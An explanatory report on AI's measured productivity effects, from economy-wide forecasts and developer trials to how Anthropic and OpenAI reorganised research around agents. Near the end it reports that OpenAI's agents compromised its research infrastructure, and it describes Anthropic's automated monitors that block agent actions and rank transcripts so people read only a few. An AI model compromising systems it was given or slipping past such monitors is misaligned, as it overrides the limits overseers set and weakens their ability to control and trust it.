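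In simulations, growth explodes if machines eventually do every task, but becomes very slow if 3 percent of tasks always need people. In the simulations where AI continues past trends, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years. During that time, growth data alone could not show whether a bottleneck was permanent or temporary.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's forecast

Saving coal did little for electrified factories because fuel was a small share of their costs. Hulten's theorem extends this reasoning to a whole economy. When markets work well and the changes are small, the gain in total factor productivity is the sum of all activities' cost savings, each weighted by the activity's share of national output. This sum doesn't depend on how the industries are connected.

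Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses this theorem to predict AI's effect over ten years. He starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of output, and another that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those. That leaves 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent. With an average cost saving of about 14 percent, the result is:

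0.046 × 0.144 = 0.66 percent over ten years

This is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu lowers the estimate to under 0.53 percent in total because many of the remaining tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success, so they will be harder for AI to learn.

Acemoglu's method is close to Amdahl's law with small numbers. For the researcher whose coding becomes ten times faster, coding's share is 0.5 and the saving is 90 percent, so costs fall by 45 percent and output per hour rises by a factor of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. When the share and the saving are as small as Acemoglu's, σ makes almost no difference, so his forecast depends on his inputs and on what he leaves out.

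In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula as Acemoglu with their own reading of the evidence and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, around ten times his figure. They also estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points a year by comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions. This second estimate is uncertain because it is unclear how much of those earlier surges the technologies caused.

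Other forecasts vary just as much, and nobody yet knows the formula's inputs to within a factor of ten. Haskel and Corrado cite a range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year for labour productivity, mostly from studies that add up tasks in this way. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* calculated 1.8 points a year from its model's own estimates of time saved. The company later halved this figure to allow for tasks at which the model fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

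*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a more basic objection, that the forecast claims to cover AI's whole economic impact but leaves out the most important channels. Adding up savings on existing tasks does miss any effect of AI on the rate of invention. That may be acceptable in a ten-year forecast for a national economy, but an AI lab's output is invention, so the formula would miss most of what matters there.

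### When ideas get harder to find

In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces new ideas. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In their version, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. R is research effort, a combination of researchers, agents and computing power for experiments. With a constant c, the annual growth of A is:

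g(A) = c × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two co-authors found in 2020 that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate, which means β is well above zero.

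For growth to stay constant, effort has to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. In the long run, therefore:

g(A) = (λ / β) × g(R)

For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti use λ = 1 and β = 3, taken from Bloom and colleagues, so efficiency grows only a third as fast as effort. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1.

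The table shows annual growth in efficiency for different paths of research effort, assuming that λ and β equal 1 and that efficiency initially grows 10 percent a year.

| Year | Effort constant | Effort doubles once | Effort grows 10% a year | Effort doubles once, then grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 10% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 7.1% | 11.1% | 10% | 15.2% |
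| 10 | 5.3% | 7.1% | 10% | 12.7% |
| 20 | 3.4% | 4.2% | 10% | 10.9% |

Doubling effort once raises growth immediately, but the effect fades as the easier ideas run out. Steadily growing effort sustains growth. If effort is already growing steadily, a one-time doubling eventually leaves efficiency about twice as high as it would have been, but its growth rate returns to 10 percent. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example of such a one-time gain.

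In AI the effect would fade much faster, because efficiency already triples each year. With the same exponents, doubling effort would leave growth only 20 percent above its old rate after one year and 6 percent after two. If coding agents raised a lab's research effort by a factor of 1.77 and then never improved, the lab would end up about six months ahead of its old path and stay there.

But agents improve, and better agents raise research effort again. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the next tripling to happen just as fast, those 7 points would have to roughly triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

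Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9 percent per point. They base this on Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and on Anthropic's staff reporting, between the two releases, that AI had made them four times as productive. They think the self-reported figure is very likely too high. But 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold.

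Feedback below the threshold can still help substantially. At 9 percent per point, a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to another 0.56 percent, then another 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of 2.3 percent. Progress would be faster while the feedback lasted, but it would not keep accelerating by itself.

The feedback may also weaken. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for a process that agents can improve and 50 for one they can't. However good the agents become, training will still take at least 50 units. Some improvements also have limits. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which agents quickly remove the inefficiencies they are good at finding, after which progress slows until they can work on the rest.

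## Have AI tools raised output in software firms and the wider economy?

AI coding tools have greatly increased the amount of code developers write, but firms release only somewhat more software, and nobody can yet separate AI's effect on national productivity from other causes. At one company that set out to double its engineers' output, the number of code changes per engineer doubled within ten months. Among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, AI tools raised the number of small code changes by 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Much of the gain disappears between those two stages, where people still check, combine and approve the code.

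### METR's trials

METR's 2025 trial is now mainly of historical interest because the developers used AI tools from February to June of that year. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects and split large ones into pieces that would take an hour or two. For each of the 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Hard tasks should therefore have been about equally common in both groups, so a difference in average time should come from the tools.

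In a trial that METR (2026) recounts in a later update, tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that people need a lot of practice before the tools save them much time. The trial covered only people who knew their own projects very well, so it is not a good guide to programmers in general. But the gap between perceived and measured speed is a reason to distrust later surveys.

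In August 2025 METR started a second trial, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI reduced completion time by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent increase in completion time.

These figures probably understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. If a developer has one such task and nine others that take 2 hours either way, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47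 percent. If the developer holds back the large task, the trial shows no gain.

Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long a task took, because they did other work while they waited. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models cause "material acceleration", but this kind of trial has become unreliable.

Surveys do not require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answer was that AI had made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. The median respondent also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved mostly different people, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the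 lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. Only two had public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the change. About 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer.

METR's newest estimate compares two groups that both had AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of examples.) METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

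This is the gain from a newer model over an older one, so the gain over working without AI should be larger. For example, if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. The task resembles AI lab work more closely than most software tasks do. But it is a single task with a clear measure of success, and AI agents are especially good at such tasks.

### One company's attempt to double its output

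In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main body of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use, so it probably gained more than a typical firm would.

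| Measure | Before or early in the rollout | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Spending on Claude Code per developer per month | $42 | $856 |

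The company reached its target in the tenth month. Output hardly changed when the officer announced the goal. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising, to 1.51 times the old level after three months, 1.55 times after six and 1.99 times after nine. This fits Willison's suspicion about practice, but the models also improved over those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

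The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI raised output 1.46 times, well below the raw increase of 2.09 times. They compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that applied to the whole company, such as pressure to meet the target. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive people may use it more. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, put the average gain at 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods underestimate AI's effect, because they count the steep rise of early 2026 as an effect of the period rather than of AI.

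The median pull request grew by three-quarters, which suggests that engineers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. However, none of this shows that the additional code was worth writing, and some of the bug fixes may have repaired faults in AI-written code.

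Seniority made little difference among engineers. Adopting AI raised output by 27 percent in the lowest rank and by around 40 percent in the higher ranks, but the difference could be due to chance. Managers gained 86 percent, perhaps because many had written little code before. Gains varied more with the age of the code, from 44 percent in projects created since 2022 to 12 percent in older ones, which is not statistically different from zero. Old factories also gained less than new ones from electric motors and industrial AI. But the company's newer projects also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not explain the difference.

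The tools also became a noticeable cost. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. AI spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to about $19, which is still small compared with an engineer's pay.

Review was the bottleneck. The company's developers submitted 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer handled twice as many. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many without comment. AI programs did most of the additional reviewing. AI-written changes that people reviewed took about 20 percent longer to go from the reviewer's first look to the merge than other changes of the same size.

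The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not fall suddenly. Hidden faults and code that is hard to maintain can take much longer to cause trouble. The company's measure of success would not have included these problems anyway, because it counted only merged changes.

### From code to released software

A pull request is an intermediate step towards finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from the first code changes to the release of a finished version. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table shows output after developers adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside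 the developer, and agents that complete whole tasks alone.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (small saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40 percent, the first kind of agent brought the total increase to 140 percent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. Releases rose by 10 percent with autocomplete and by 30 percent with all three. Better tools therefore led to more released software, but the percentage gain in releases fell from a quarter of the gain in commits with autocomplete to a sixth with all three.

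Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, so more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. Kwa considered values below 0.5 implausible for an AI lab. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kwa's is between coding and the rest of a researcher's work. But the difference matters a great deal for very capable tools. If coding starts as half of the work, even instant coding could make a researcher at most 2.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.25, compared with 4 times at 0.5.

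Releases are an imperfect measure of output too. One release can contain a single correction or fifty new features, so if developers with AI put more into each release, their output grew by more than 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the new software, with data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome, but the total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase on any of the four platforms. A larger share failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional applications are worse, or people have not found them yet.

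App stores leave out software that firms make for themselves or sell to other businesses. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, cover more of this software, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more pull requests. These gains are smaller than those in the GitHub data, partly because the averages include engineers who did not use the tools.

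Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the items that engineers closed in their firm's task-tracking system, which they do once the code is in use. The increase was small and statistically insignificant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. Engineers might have been closing fewer but larger items, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each item would take, and found that the average did not change. They also found no clear sign that firms had used the gain to employ fewer engineers, although the study could have missed a fall of as much as 13.8 percent. Code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more code back for changes.

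The company in He's study avoided some of this delay by handing reviews to AI. Demirer and colleagues also expect AI to reduce delays in the later stages as it improves, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. A firm can apparently do so within a year if it accepts that people will read much less of its code. Whether this is worthwhile depends on faults that none of these studies ran long enough to observe.

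### National productivity

American productivity growth has been respectable but not exceptional. Output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is faster than the 1.3 percent a year of 2005 to 2015 but slower than the 2.8 percent of the computer revival. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter alone, so growth averaged only about 1.6 percent a year in the three quarters before. A single quarter is weak evidence of a new trend, especially as the Bureau often revises its estimates.

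The optimistic case draws on the J-curve of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. If firms' unrecorded spending on training and reorganisation for AI is now levelling off, the rise from 1.3 to 2.1 percent could be the start of the curve's upward part.

Acemoglu forecasts that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity. If he is right, at least seven-eighths of the 0.8-point rise has some other cause, such as strong demand or more ordinary investment. Software development, where people use AI most, is too small to make up the difference. Software is about 2 percent of American output, so producing 30 percent more of it with the same workers and machines would raise national output by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 percent in total, or 0.15 points a year over the four years since autocomplete tools appeared. Even this estimate assumes that the extra releases are as valuable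 as earlier ones and that every developer gained as much as the adopters on GitHub.

AI tools may not have spread far enough to raise output across the economy. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4 percent. Productivity growth has also been uneven across industries. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturing productivity grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent, so any recent gain came mostly from other industries. The use of AI mainly in offices could explain this pattern, but so could many other things.

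Data on how firms use AI complicate the optimistic case. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations. All five researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. The amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had adopted it by June 2025. Adopters tended to be large companies that spent heavily on research, and the researchers think firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

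If firms' spending on reorganisation is growing nearly as fast as their use of AI, the economy should still be in the early part of the J-curve, where measured growth is too low. The 2.1 percent would then understate the true rate, and something other than the end of the investment phase would have to explain the recent rise. But the amount of text AI tools process is only a rough guide to investment. Longer answers raise the total without any reorganisation, and firms that adopted early may be benefiting while others are just starting. Defenders of the J-curve could settle part of this by estimating when AI-related investment will level off and how much faster productivity should then grow.

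### How long the delay has been

Developers at the company He and colleagues studied doubled the number of changes they submitted after about nine months of using AI. Computers took much longer, with their largest measured effect on firms appearing over five to seven years. The comparison favors AI, however, because the computer studies measured firms' output, while He and colleagues measured an intermediate step. For finished software, the delay in most firms was not over by March 2026, when Chen and Stratton's data end. Agents had then been in wide use for only about a year, which is too short to tell a delay from a permanent limit.

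The short delay in coding also helps explain why study results differ. Randomised trials on isolated tasks found that AI made developers 21 to 56 percent faster, while METR's first trial found a slowdown. He and colleagues suggest that short studies measure only the initial gain, and that mature projects, like those in METR's trial, have the least to gain.

AI labs resemble the most favourable cases in these studies. Their engineers use the newest models heavily, and much of their code is recent. Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person is far larger than the doubling at He's company, although the baselines differ. Some of the later bottlenecks may also matter less at labs, because a researcher who builds a tool for one team does not need to find customers, and code for a single experiment does not need years of maintenance.

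But a mistake in that code can make the experiment misleading, so someone still has to check the result. The lab also has to wait for computing power, which few ordinary software firms need on the same scale. The 30 percent gain in releases is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI tools speed up a lab's research, and could be too low or too high.

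## How have AI labs reorganised around their own tools?

AI labs have changed most where agents' results are easy to check. Most OpenAI researchers now run several agents at once, and agents monitor training runs and repair infrastructure. Anthropic's model Claude writes most of the company's code and reads every proposed change to it. People still choose what to research, decide which results to trust and correct agents on long tasks. Most of the labs' published figures measure how much they use agents or how much work gets done, and few measure what the work achieves.

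### Inputs, activities and results

An hour of agent time is an input to research. Merging code and running experiments are activities that may lead nowhere. A result is a finished task or, eventually, a better model. METR (2026) also separates AI's contribution to research inputs from growth in capabilities, which it calls a lagging measure because the gains appear only once a lab has built them into a model.

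The table sorts the main figures this way. They come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the measurements Anthropic released in September, and two OpenAI reports that share the main title *Research acceleration*, from September and November 2026.

| Measure | Earlier level | Later level | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Activity |
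| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) | Activity |
| Anthropic: research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Activity |
| OpenAI: agent-workdays per researcher per day | Under 1 (before June 2026) | 5.7 (October 2026) | Input |
| OpenAI: 2–4 hour tasks that agents finish unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | Result, for single tasks |
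| OpenAI: 4–8 hour tasks that agents finish unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | Result, for single tasks |

OpenAI's November report lists code, experiments and the company's own version of the capability index as outputs, but only the index measures the output of AI research.

### From writing code to directing it

Anthropic's figure for the share of its code written by Claude, over 80 percent, is probably too low. It covers only code merged into the company's main software, and the system that attributes code to Claude misses some of what Claude wrote. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

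Code per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024, even though staff began using chatbots in 2023 and copied short pieces of code from them into their own files. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. The article's introduction instead compares this figure with 2021 to 2025, which would make the rise since 2024 somewhat larger. Chatbots alone seem to have changed little, and the gain came once engineers could hand over whole pieces of work. But the models also became far more capable in those years, so the chart doesn't show how much of the gain came from better tools and how much from better ways of using them.

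Anthropic calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. Some of the extra code also did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Anthropic probably would not have paid someone to do that, so the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

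The September measurements cover research as well as code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate, which counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

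The index weights tasks by human working time, so Amdahl's law can be used to estimate roughly what speedup 26 percent could mean. If those tasks took people no time and everything else took as long as before, researchers would be 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, which would increase the gain, but supervising it takes time, which would reduce the gain. The grades are also uncertain because Claude assessed its own share of the work.

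### Several agents at once

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. The count includes agents running at the same time and subagents started by other agents, so ten agents running for two and a half hours each count the same as one running for 25 hours, whether or not they produce anything useful.

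By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On an average day, more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at some point. Ordinary users run far fewer agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that only a little over 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran three or more at once at any point in a week during the first half of 2026.

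Spending grew even faster than running time. The median researcher's daily spending on agents roughly quadrupled, from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Emberson estimates a similar pace from the company's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Average running time rose by a factor of only 1.8 between August and October, so an hour of agent time probably became about twice as expensive, although comparing a median with an average is inexact. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists OpenAI's explanations, which include a move to more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave. The dollar figures therefore exaggerate how much more work researchers handed over to agents.

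Use also varied widely among researchers. In October, those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 of agent time a day, almost ten times as much as the median researcher. The heaviest users may have found a much better way to work that most of their colleagues have yet to adopt, or they may be running expensive jobs that few others need, or wasting a good deal of computing power.

### What agents can finish alone

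Success rates are more informative than running time because they measure results, though only for single tasks. The rates in the table roughly doubled for tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better task selection could explain part of the rise. The company also used AI to classify the outcomes.

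Even a success rate well below half can be useful. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, and it takes half an hour to brief an agent and check its work. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. The average time is then:

0.5 + (1 − success rate) × 6 hours

At March's 13 percent this comes to 5.7 hours, which is hardly worth the trouble. At October's 35 percent it is 4.4 hours, making the researcher 1.4 times as fast. The gain could be larger in practice, because a researcher can often correct an agent instead of starting again. According to OpenAI, in the six months before its September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

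Success depends on the kind of work as well as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when they wrote code for running finished models. A lab can therefore hand over most of the monitoring to agents, but it still needs engineers for the code that runs models.

Anthropic's tests show a similar gap between carrying out research and choosing what to research. In one test, Claude has to make the training code for a small model run as fast as possible. The best average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so it is a poor guide to how much faster a real training run could become.

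Another project gave agents more freedom in studying whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000 in computing power, or $22.50 an hour. But people had chosen a problem with a clear score, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

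Anthropic also found 129 cases where its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude preferred Claude's suggestion 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. In 127 cases where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 percent of the time. Claude is therefore more useful for catching researchers' mistakes than for replacing their judgement.

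OpenAI's researchers expressed a similar view in interviews for the November report, where they criticised agents' research judgement. When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, they credited people with them. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Review and requests for help

At Anthropic, the growth in code made human review a bottleneck, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied. An automated Claude reviewer now looks for bugs and security flaws in each change before it can enter the main code. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on old code, it found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. This is valuable because human reviewers had missed those bugs, but the other two-thirds would still have got through. The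 figure also does not include false alarms, which take up engineers' time.

Anthropic supervises the agents' actions in a similar way. IT之家 reports that agents made over a billion decisions in August and that an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 20,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer checks. People read only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Nobody could read them all, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how well the automatic systems rank them.

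Researchers also ask each other for less help. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them to spend the time improving its systems. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people. These are measures of activity, but they suggest that people are saving time, since the researcher no longer waits for an answer and the expert no longer stops other work to give one.

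Asking Claude instead of colleagues may also have drawbacks. One Anthropic employee described the old requests for help as a "gift economy" of small favours, and regretted that each question to Claude is a lost chance to work with a colleague. Another said that on bad days, when everything breaks, they realise how little they understand of their own recent work. A lab could lose productivity if its researchers no longer learn from one another how their systems fail, as the old factories did when they dropped useful habits while adopting industrial AI.

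### Experiments and computing power

Running experiments contributes more directly to better models than writing code does, because a lab has to test an idea before using it. In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since it began counting in January 2025. It added that its computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents were not the only possible cause.

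Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads the charts in OpenAI's second report as showing that experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising by November, even though agent use had grown about tenfold since July and code per contributor had reached about eight times its old level. Grendel1209 takes this as a reason to doubt METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic, since OpenAI's models are not far behind. This is weak evidence about Anthropic, because the two labs may use their agents differently and a count of experiments does not measure how large or well chosen they are. But the slowdown in experiments is what one would expect if computing power limits OpenAI's research.

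In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run as soon as chips became free.

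Anthropic's staff also now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. When a lab already has more ideas than it can test, an agent can speed up research only by picking better experiments or making each one cheaper.

### What researchers think agents are worth

Staff estimates are an attempt to measure results directly. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excluded extra work such as the 800 fixes. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

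OpenAI asked a different question. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep frontier agents for three months. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, agents make each person 10/6, or about 1.7, times as productive. The answer about computing power implies a smaller gain. By Greenblatt's formula, a 30 percent cut in computing power cancels out a speed-up in researchers' work of:

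(1 / 0.7)^(0.45 / 0.55) = 1.34

These values are far below four. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output. But it made respondents compare agents with things whose value they know well, which is harder than naming a multiple. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The median answers in METR's survey were similar. The newer model may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's poll, but a typical gain below two in the first half of 2026 seems more likely than a gain of four.

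### Old shafts and new layouts

The changes at AI labs resemble the stages of factory electrification, though each took a year or two instead of decades.

| Factories | AI labs |
|---|---|
| One large motor turns the old shafts | A chatbot suggests code and an engineer copies it into a file (2023–2025) |
| A motor for each group of machines | An agent writes whole files and an engineer reviews each change (2025–2026) |
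| A motor on every machine | Each researcher runs several agents, which can delegate to others (2026) |
| A new layout in the order of the work | Automatic review and monitoring, with people handling exceptions (partly in place) |

Human review of every change is the clearest case of adding AI tools to an old process without reorganising it, because the agent's work still moves on only as fast as a person can read it. Automatic review helps only to the extent that it replaces human reading. In June 2026 Anthropic had an automatic reviewer and still called human review a bottleneck, which suggests that the company had mostly added the reviewer to the old process. The monitoring of agents' actions is a reorganised process, because people see only the cases that automatic systems pass to them.

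Running many agents in parallel also changes how work is organised, since the researcher supervises several tasks instead of doing one at a time. The number of agents a researcher can supervise depends on how often they need help. If each needs ten minutes of attention an hour, a researcher can run at most six, with no time left for other work. If each needs two minutes, the limit is 30. Reducing how often agents need help may therefore raise a researcher's output more than making them faster.

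The choice of what to research has changed least. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, with large increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the total. That share probably understates the agents' influence, because a decision about what to test next may take only a few words. Still, OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

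Reorganisation also disrupted OpenAI's work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and teams had to rebuild their workflows. From January to September, estimated workweeks spent on safety and alignment rose 77 percent, and the absolute rise was the largest of any research area the company tracked. Some of the increase came from new hires and some from staff who moved from other work.

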